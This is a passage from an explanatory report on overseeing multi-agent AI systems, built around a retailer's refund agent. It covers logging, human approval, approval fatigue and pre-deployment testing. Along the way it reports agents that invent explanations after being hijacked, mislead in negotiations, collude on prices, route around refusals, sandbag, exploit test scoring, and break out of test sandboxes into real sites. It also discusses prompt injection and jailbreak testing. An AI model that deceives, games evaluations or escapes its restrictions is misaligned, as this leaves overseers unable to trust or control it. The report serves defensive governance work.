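Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, messages and intermediate outputs, along with the context it had at the time. For a refund, this includes the original e-mail, the policy and model versions, and every tool response. They also suggest recording how each agent interpreted what it received, so that an investigator can find the step at which "the customer asked about a refund" became "the customer is entitled to a refund". Logs this detailed contain a lot of personal data, so the retailer has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

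### Why an agent's explanation isn't a record of its causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Reid and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't necessarily show why a model acted, because the model can write down one strategy and follow another. Dziemian and colleagues add that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for a malicious action.

Suppose the agent writes that it paid because the parcel arrived on 3 November. If the warehouse log contains no lookup, the explanation is false. The cause is harder to establish if the parcel did arrive but the e-mail also contained an injected instruction to pay, because the explanation can't show which of them led to the payment. The retailer could then rerun the case in a test system, several times with the instruction and several times without it. If the agent pays equally often either way, the instruction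 probably made no difference.

Written reasoning is still useful. For some hard tasks, the model can't reach the answer without writing certain steps down, so those steps reveal something about how it works. In the trial by Google and the Singapore agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance often included irrelevant personal details. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew, which gave the testers an idea of how to change its instructions.

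A model's reasoning could become less informative if its developer rewards reasoning that passes inspection, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the results of such monitoring out of training, but a deployer can't enforce this. Dayos's reviewers, who audit their agent's recorded reasoning, would learn more if they also compared it with the logs of the systems the agent used.

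### How small errors add up over many steps

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step sounds reliable. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing the task without an error is *pⁿ*:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
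| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in about two out of five 50-step tasks. The refund agent takes far fewer steps. If a refund takes five, its overall error rate of 0.5% corresponds to about one mistake per thousand steps. At that rate, an agent that handled a whole warehouse dispute in 50 steps would make a mistake in about one dispute in twenty.

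Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. Software that caught and corrected nine in ten mistakes after each step would raise the success rate for 50 steps at 99% from 61% to 95%. Errors can also share a cause. Suppose a smudged scan makes the agent fail at every step of one 50-step task in a hundred, and the agent makes no other mistakes. Each step still has a 99% success rate, but 99% of tasks are free of errors, rather than 61%.

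The result can also be worse than the formula predicts. Agents may forget earlier instructions or lose track of their objective as a task gets longer, so later steps may be less reliable. The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. Barrak, whom Reid and colleagues cite, studied a chain of agents in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed plan at the start was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors.

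The Gradient Institute's report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery, and the production agent begins planning on the same figure. Testing the purchasing agent alone would find nothing wrong, because it does its own task correctly. Comparing the forecast with last year's sales before placing any orders would probably catch the error.

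### When agents pass on false information

When a colleague sends a strange number, people often ask about it, but agents tend to accept it and build on it. Agents also fill gaps without asking. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

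A false statement can become harder to correct once it is in a shared file. In mid-2025, agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share computers and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet was asked to look it up and created an empty file with the list's name, which the other agents took as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

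This is one episode with older models, but it happened in a live system. Labels showing the creator and source of each shared file would have helped. The retailer should likewise treat a note from another agent as unverified until someone checks it against the order or warehouse system.

Malicious instructions can spread in the same way. In what Lee and Tiwari call prompt infection, the injected text includes an instruction for each agent that reads it to pass the text on. A tag can stay attached to the text as it moves between agents within one company, but the tag is lost when the text passes to another company unless both companies have agreed to preserve it.

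Reid and colleagues sort systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can move from the first case to the last without noticing. If a customer lets her personal AI assistant e-mail a retailer's refund agent, the retailer is dealing with an agent it doesn't control, and the e-mail may look just like one she wrote herself.

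Even honest companies can misunderstand each other's data. A retailer's agent might use "refunded" to mean that it has approved a payment, while the customer's agent takes it to mean that the money has arrived. Correct formatting doesn't prevent this, so the companies also have to agree on what the words mean.

### Shared models that fail alike

A second agent is a weaker check on the first if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the refund agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 refunds a month. If a second agent has the same error rate and its errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same refund about once every four months. If the second agent uses the same model and repeats half of the first one's errors, 25 wrong refunds will get through every month.

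Independence is hard to achieve, even with different models. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pay a refund, two wrong answers always match, so agreement is even weaker evidence that the answer is right.

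Discussion among agents can make matters worse, because developers train models to be agreeable and agents tend to drift towards the majority view. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and prompts, and having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. In the AI Village, the false contact list spread even though the agents ran on models from several companies. For refunds, checking the warehouse database is a better second opinion than asking another model, because the database doesn't depend on the same text.

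### Conflicting goals and collusion

Agents can each follow their instructions and still produce a bad result together. IMDA describes a retailer's support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. The support agent could promise a customer a refund that the other agent then blocks. Testing either agent alone would not reveal this conflict. The retailer has to decide which goal comes first and make the support agent check with the payment system before promising a refund.

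Agents that represent different people also have reasons to mislead each other. In simulated negotiations, agents have misrepresented their position to get a better deal, even though nobody told them to. A customer's shopping agent might falsely claim to have posted a parcel to get a faster refund. The warehouse check protects the retailer from this just as it would if the customer had lied.

Collusion harms people outside the system. Suppose the retailer and its competitors each have a pricing agent that aims to increase profit. Each agent may learn that rivals match its price cuts and follow its price rises. Prices can then settle at a high level without the agents messaging each other. Assad and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found that after petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. Those algorithms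 weren't language models, and the evidence on language models comes from simulations.

Agents might also communicate through signals that a person reading their messages would miss, such as a choice of words or the timing of a bid. Structured messages leave less room for this, but agents can still watch each other's prices.

Most of these problems are still uncommon in business. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents across departments, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. But collusion will be difficult to control once it appears, because it raises the profits of the companies that would have to report it. The operator of an online marketplace is better placed to notice and respond to it, since the operator can see every seller's prices and suspend agents whose prices keep rising together.

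## Making human approval effective

The retailer has an employee approve every change of bank details and every refund above 150 euros. Her approval reduces risk only if she would notice a bad request and refuse it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, including when it happens and how it can fail.

### From approving every action to auditing afterwards

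IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
2. The agent and a person work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
3. The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example for a payment above a set amount.
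4. The agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

The refund agent needs different degrees for different actions. It can look up orders under the fourth and pay refunds under the third, but it should change bank details only under the first. If the retailer chose one degree for the whole agent, it would either overwhelm the employee with order lookups or let the agent change bank details without the employee seeing it.

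An audit is enough for actions that the retailer can reverse or where it can tolerate a mistake. Because refunds are held for 24 hours, a same-day audit can still stop a wrong payment, whereas an audit a week later can only detect it.

### Where to put checkpoints

The risk tiers already require a checkpoint for changes to bank details. IMDA suggests four reasons for adding a checkpoint: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Its example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the refund agent, it might be twenty refunds to one customer in a day, each below 150 euros. A customer who has been defrauded before could set her own limit, such as requiring a phone call before anyone changes her account.

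The retailer should require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo and would do significant harm if wrong. Irreversibility alone is a poor reason for a checkpoint. IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible, and the refund agent sends thousands of e-mails a month, nearly all harmless.

Reviewers can also overlook the decisions an AI system makes against people. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined recruitment systems that score candidates. Employers told it that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates, and so were in effect rubber-stamping those rejections, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*.

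X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking and trains them to recognise candidates its agents tend to misjudge, such as people with unusual careers. That training helps only if recruiters open those candidates' files. The retailer has a similar problem, because an employee who approves large refunds never sees the honest customers the agent turned away. She should also get a sample of the agent's refusals.

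### What a reviewer needs to see

A good approval request is short, states the risk and mentions side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 31, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code in that script.

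For a change of bank details, the employee could see this:

> This change would send Mrs Silva's future refunds to a new bank account ending in 4821. She logged in at 10:42 from a device we haven't seen before. Her current bank account has been on file for six years. A refund of 85 euros is waiting. Money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. You can approve, edit or refuse this change.

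Ordinary software should fill in these facts from the login and customer systems. If the agent wrote the request, an attacker who had hijacked the agent could make the change sound harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate such attacks, as well as others that deliberately wear reviewers down.

The request also omits any recommendation from the agent, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from the action.

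Letting the approver edit a request is useful when only part of it is wrong. Amazon Web Services offers developers both a yes-or-no confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. If a customer returns one of two pairs of shoes and the agent proposes a refund of 180 euros, the employee can change the amount to 90 euros instead of refusing and starting again.

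Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. The retailer should require one for both approvals and refusals, because requiring it only for refusals would give a busy employee a reason to approve.

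If nobody answers an approval request, the system should block the action. A large refund then stays on hold, the old bank details remain in place, and the customer learns that a person will look at the request the next day. The rule shouldn't apply to safety measures, so an employee should be able to suspend payments at midnight without waiting for someone else's approval.

The system also has to enforce a refusal, because agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. If the employee refuses a refund of 200 euros, the agent might propose two refunds of 100. The payment system should record the refusal against the order and block further refunds until a person reopens the order.

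### Tencent's permission scheme for its coding agent

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code. IMDA describes its default permissions:

| Action | Approval needed | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list directories | None | – |
| Edit files | Yes | Until the session ends |
| Run shell commands, which control the computer directly | Yes | Permanently, for that project or command |
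| Fetch material from the network | Yes | Not specified |
| Use external tools | Depends on rules to allow, ask or deny; a newly connected server also needs a trust check | Depends on the rules |

Users and organisations can change the default for each project. A prototype with no real passwords may need few approvals for routine edits, whereas a project with access to customers' data needs more. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do, including any side effects. In one example, it says the command will make a compressed copy of a database without changing the original.

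The scheme requires approval only for actions that need it, but shell commands can do some of the worst damage and their approvals last longest. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, an engineer may have permanently allowed the agent to download a page of documentation. If a later command downloads the same page but also writes an unexpected file, the system can request approval again, provided the monitor detects the difference. IMDA doesn't report how often engineers refuse a request or how often they miss a dangerous one.

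### Experiments on automation bias

Expertise only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the effect may differ in a real clinic.

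People supervising agents make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard.

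Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven and six people in those groups. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one bad incident won't keep the retailer's employee careful for long.

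Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of this overreach. In a second group, a model approved the safe actions and referred the rest to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach, but people still approved 46% of those cases.

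A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, a customer who chooses "ask me" may get less protection than she expects.

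Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved about a third of the overreach.

Rare errors are harder to catch. In laboratory searches modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, whereas only one in 200 of the refund agent's payments is wrong.

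### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, according to data Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to refuse when a request seems worth reading.

Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved actions that users had approved automatically.

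According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (9% compared with 5%), so some have probably switched from approving actions to monitoring them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

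Anthropic also measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

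The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support making the classifier its default. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, though hasty testers may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss most of them.

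### Reviewing 10,000 refunds

Suppose the retailer asks employees to approve every refund, and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving the month's 10,000 refunds would take 83 hours. If employees instead spent three minutes reviewing each of the riskiest 5%, the 500 reviews would take 25 hours.

Fifty of the 10,000 refunds are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refunds they see. The result of selective review depends on how many errors the selection finds:

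| | Review everything | Riskiest 5%, containing 40 of the errors | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a month | 83 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong refunds seen | 50 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Caught | 30 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Let through | 20 | 26 | 48.5 |

Full review catches the most errors but is a poor use of time. At 40 euros per refund, it saves 1,200 euros, or about 14 euros an hour, which is probably less than the employee costs. Reviewing a good selection saves 960 euros, or about 38 euros an hour. Reviewing a random selection saves 60 euros in 25 hours, or 2.40 euros an hour.

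The table uses the same 60% catch rate in every column, which makes full review look better than it is. An employee with three minutes can compare the e-mail, the order and the warehouse record, while one with 30 seconds can do little more than read the amount. If careful reviewers caught 90% of the errors they saw, selective review would catch more errors than full review at 60% once the selection contained more than two thirds of them. If the catch rate under full review fell to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, 43 of the 50 wrong refunds would get through.

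A three-minute review is still a light check. If one employee can do only ten thorough reviews per working day, 500 reviews a month would need two and a half employees.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with a model in which each request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention. In the model, sending more actions for review can make the system less safe, and the safest share to review is below 100%. This result comes from a simulation with assumed fatigue, so it supports the principle but can't be used to set the retailer's ideal share.

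### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change the agent's proposals (the override rate). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve without looking, or that the agent is usually right. A perfect reviewer of all 10,000 refunds would override 0.5% of them and a careless one who approved everything would override none, a difference that an owner could easily miss in a report.

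The override rate is more informative for the riskiest 500 refunds. If 40 of those refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 8% of the 500, and one who catches 60% of the errors would override 4.8%. But the retailer doesn't know in advance how many are wrong. A rise in the rate could also mean the agent has got worse or the reviewer has started refusing honest claims.

Response time has a similar weakness. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Careful people take longer, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect after they found it. Participants who caught defects also spent a greater share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that counts clicks would therefore undervalue the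 best reviewers. The retailer can use response times to find extreme cases, such as someone who approves forty changes of bank details in two minutes.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure the catch rate. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The retailer could add false requests to the employee's queue, such as a change of bank details right after a password reset, and have the payment system discard any she approves. She should know that the retailer does this but not when. Planting errors also makes bad requests less rare, which may help her stay alert.

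A few planted errors won't give a precise estimate of how many errors the employee catches. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%, so the retailer should pool several months of results before it draws conclusions about anyone. The planted errors also have to look real, because reviewers may learn to recognise artificial ones. Even realistic errors test only for kinds of fraud that somebody has thought of.

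If reviewers do badly, the remedy may be to send them fewer requests or give them better information. Punishing them for missed errors would encourage them to refuse anything doubtful, so honest customers would wait longer for their money.

### Whether oversight at machine speed is a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that it can't keep up with agents. An agent can take more actions in a minute than a person can read, and the person sees only part of what led to each one. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. They also see a clear risk that people who approve an AI's recommendations will eventually stop using their own judgement. The organisation would then have a person approving each decision without really checking it, though this might still satisfy a law that requires oversight.

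Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when needed. A clerk who has only clicked "approve" for two years may no longer remember how to investigate a disputed refund.

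Some critics argue for fewer checkpoints. They are largely right about routine actions such as small refunds, but much less convincing about 200 changes of bank details. The agent can't make these changes itself, so each request can wait until the employee has read it, however fast the agent works.

Automated monitors can cover the actions that people no longer check. In Anthropic's test, the classifier did far better than the testers and wasn't subject to fatigue. But if a monitor only refers doubtful actions to a person, that person's weaknesses still affect the outcome. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, and people approved nearly half of them. A fixed limit in the payment system avoids this problem because it needs no reviewer.

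Making actions reversible gives people more time to review them. As well as holding refunds for 24 hours, the retailer could delay the first payment to a new bank account by three days and notify the customer at her old contact address. A hold is useful only if somebody checks the action before the hold ends, and some actions, such as revealing a customer's address, cannot be made reversible.

None of these measures keeps the employee's skills fresh. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and preserving their knowledge of the underlying work. The retailer could have each reviewer spend one day a week handling refund requests from start to finish without the agent. This would take a fifth of her time, and the argument for it is based mostly on research into other kinds of automation. The retailer could test it by comparing how many planted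 errors she catches before and after the change.

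## Testing before release and deciding whether to deploy

The refund agent now has spending caps, a required login for changes to bank details, a log it can't edit and an employee who approves the riskiest requests. Before relying on these controls to protect customers' money, the retailer has to find out whether they work, whether the agent does its job, and how much remains unknown after testing.

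### A test plan for the refund agent

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows the organisation's procedures, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors and unusual cases. ASD's ACSC also recommends simulated attacks and chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| What the retailer tests | Example | Correct result |
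|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A customer returns one of two pairs | The agent refunds that pair only |
| Compliance with policy | Shoes arrive on day 31 of a 30-day return period | The agent declines and explains the policy |
| Tool use | An ordinary return | The agent looks up the order, checks the warehouse record and then pays the right amount |
| Response to faults | The payment system accepts a refund but its confirmation gets lost | The agent checks whether the money went out before it tries again |
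| Hostile input | An e-mail claims that a manager has waived the warehouse check | No refund |
| Controls | Someone sends the payment system a refund of 151 euros | The system holds it for an employee |

Tests of faults are easy to neglect because an agent can look fine when nothing goes wrong. An agent that retries a payment whenever the confirmation is lost will pay some customers twice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a broken search tool among the company's tests. The retailer could similarly disconnect the warehouse database and see whether the agent reports that it couldn't check a return.

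### Attempting the forbidden actions

If a tester asks the agent for a refund of 151 euros and the agent declines, the request never reaches the payment system, so the test doesn't show whether that system enforces the refund cap. To test the cap, someone has to send the request directly to a copy of the payment system, using the agent's credentials.

The retailer should do this for every limit in the agent's permissions. A tester can try to edit a log entry, change bank details with an expired pass, give a sub-agent the payment tool, or ask for two refunds of 100 euros after an employee has refused one of 200. Someone should also press the off switch while a batch of refunds is going out.

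A cap enforced by ordinary software works the same way every time, so a few well-chosen attempts (150 euros, 150.01 euros, a negative amount, another currency) are more useful than hundreds of identical ones. Controls that depend on a model or a person need many trials.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether employees could use the company's internal agent to see data they were not authorised to see. According to IMDA, Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of data, such as property and finance. It logged in to restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards forbidden data, for example from property matters to a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those an authorised user received, which can expose a leak even when the agent has reworded the information.

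Knovel also gave the system partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. IMDA doesn't report how often the system leaked, so the case is a good model for a test but doesn't show how well such controls work. For a similar test, the retailer could log in as another customer and ask about Mrs Silva's order, first directly and then as a question about "my sister's parcel".

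### Whole sequences, more than once

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. The refund agent might pay the correct amount after reading forty other customers' orders, or pay first and check the warehouse afterwards. A test that checked only the payment would pass both. Testers therefore need to see what the agent looked up, which tools it called and in what order, and who received the information.

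These records are long. IMDA suggests using ordinary software to check the structured parts, such as tool calls, and people or other models to assess the agent's reasoning. Someone still has to review the whole sequence, because steps that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in combination.

Repeating a test matters because a model can respond differently to the same e-mail. If the agent mishandles a particular e-mail one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs still have a 35% chance. IMDA also recommends testing small changes to the input, since an agent that handles "I sent the boots back" may mishandle "boots returned last week, still no money".

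ASD's ACSC advises testers to vary the agent's autonomy, its tools and the presence of other agents. It also suggests having a model attempt the same task several times and taking the best attempt, to find out what the agent can do. For the refund agent, the retailer should also look at the worst attempt, because customers will receive results like that too.

### Google and Singapore's computer-use trials

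Over about four months from August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies ran trials in which computer-use agents, which operate a screen and keyboard as a person would, tested chatbots and filled in applications for social assistance. The trials also covered checks of government websites, according to *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA).

For the website checks, testers planted dead pages, filler text and wrong web addresses, and the agent found them. But planting faults doesn't show how often an agent raises false alarms.

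In the chatbot trial, the agent had to try jailbreaks on other companies' chatbots. IMDA reports that the testers based the jailbreaks on real attacks of varying length, language and format, and used real chatbots, some in a private test environment. The agent handled different languages and formats well. But it read the screen through screenshots and had difficulty reproducing long responses accurately, a weakness that short responses would not have revealed. Slow pages and usage limits also let the testers see whether the agent could refresh a session or retry a prompt.

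CSA concludes that agents can reliably carry out large-scale safety testing, though not without errors. Its summary doesn't give an error rate, so this conclusion seems generous. An agent that miscopies a long response may leave out the only harmful sentence and pass an unsafe chatbot. The trials are better evidence for the testing method than for the agents' reliability. The method used realistic conditions, recorded each step and had people review the agent's behaviour.

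### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the retailer draws 300 refund requests at random from last year's e-mails, runs them through the complete system and finds no wrongful refunds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

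(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A failure rate of 1% would mean 100 bad refunds a month and a loss of 4,000 euros, four times what the manager has agreed to accept. The system may be far better than that, but 300 trials can't establish it. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad refunds in 10,000 | Monthly loss |
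|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 4,000 euros |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 | 2,000 euros |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 25 | 1,000 euros |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 400 euros |

The retailer therefore needs 1,200 trials without a failure to support its limit of 1,000 euros. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the highest plausible failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Running 30 e-mails ten times each doesn't amount to 300 independent trials. If the agent always fails on a certain kind of e-mail, repeating the other kinds won't reveal it. For detecting such failures, the retailer has only 30 trials, which are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

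Testing alone can't justify letting a system take actions where errors are rare but costly. At 200 changes of bank details a month, one wrong change every ten years is an error rate of one in 24,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 72,000 trials without an error, so the retailer is right to also rely on a login and an employee's approval.

Failures can also cluster in a few runs. In test runs from July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all in 10 of them. Only 8% of the runs therefore contained such an action, about half the 16% that comes from dividing 19 by 122. With so few runs, the underlying share of runs with such an action could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

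An 8% rate of unsanctioned actions is too high to dismiss as an isolated event, but it applies only to the models, tasks, tools and safeguards in those runs. Testers often give a model more freedom than a finished product would, to see what it will do. A count of unsanctioned actions also doesn't measure harm, since reading one unauthorized file and attacking another company's server could each count as one. The 8% gives the retailer a reason to test whether its agent stays within its task, but it doesn't predict how often that agent will go beyond it.

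### Why a good result can mislead

The calculation assumes that test e-mails resemble real ones. If the product team writes the test e-mails, they will probably be clear, polite and about one order each. Suppose 5% of real e-mails concern several orders and the agent gets one in five of these wrong. Those errors alone produce a failure rate of 1%, and a test without such e-mails would miss them all, however many trials it included. The retailer can reduce the problem by sampling real e-mails and replacing the customers' names, but the sample won't include new kinds of fraud that appear later.

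A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want.

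The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz suspects that the model was sandbagging, or performing below its ability, in biology tests. Some of OpenAI's own biology scores fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two sets of tests may have measured different skills, so the discrepancy is only weak evidence of sandbagging.

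*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Until those exist, the retailer can test the agent with the same instructions, tool names and kinds of data as in the live system, then compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in the first weeks after deployment. If it attempts forbidden payments twice as often with real customers, the test underestimated the risk. The direct tests of the payment system avoid this problem because they don't involve the model.

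Finally, a model can exploit the way a test is scored. If the retailer scored its agent by the share of cases it closed, the agent could raise its score by closing difficult cases without solving them. Astra did something similar in ExploitBench when it used a flaw it had memorized in training instead of the one it had been given. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test of whether a model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, while it works on difficult problems.

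The retailer should keep the expected answers and the scoring program where the agent can't read or change them, and score the agent by the payment records instead of its own report.

### When the test causes the harm

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their own websites. In September, another agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions during training and sent questions to a public chatbot.

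Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real organisations in 2026. The people affected hadn't agreed to take part and had no reason to expect an attack from a safety test.

Before the agent starts, someone should test the environment by trying to reach the internet, live databases and other companies' systems from inside it. Every attempt should fail. Blocking every connection except those on a short approved list is safer than blocking only those on a forbidden list, because nobody can foresee every route out. During risky tests, a person should also watch the outgoing traffic and be able to stop the test immediately.

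The retailer's tests carry smaller risks. If its test agent had live payment credentials, 300 trial refunds averaging 40 euros would send 12,000 euros to real people. A trial change of bank details could overwrite Mrs Silva's record. For testing, the agent needs invented customers, a payment system that moves no money and an e-mail server that delivers nothing outside the company.

Isolation makes tests less realistic, and IMDA advises organisations to weigh realism against the risk of giving an agent access to the outside world too early. Realistic copies of outside systems make this trade-off easier. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines a simulated computer with self-contained copies of web platforms, so that testers can attack an agent through both without touching a real website. Tests on a copy can still miss problems if, for example, the retailer's imitation bank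 answers every request within a second while the real one sometimes takes a minute.

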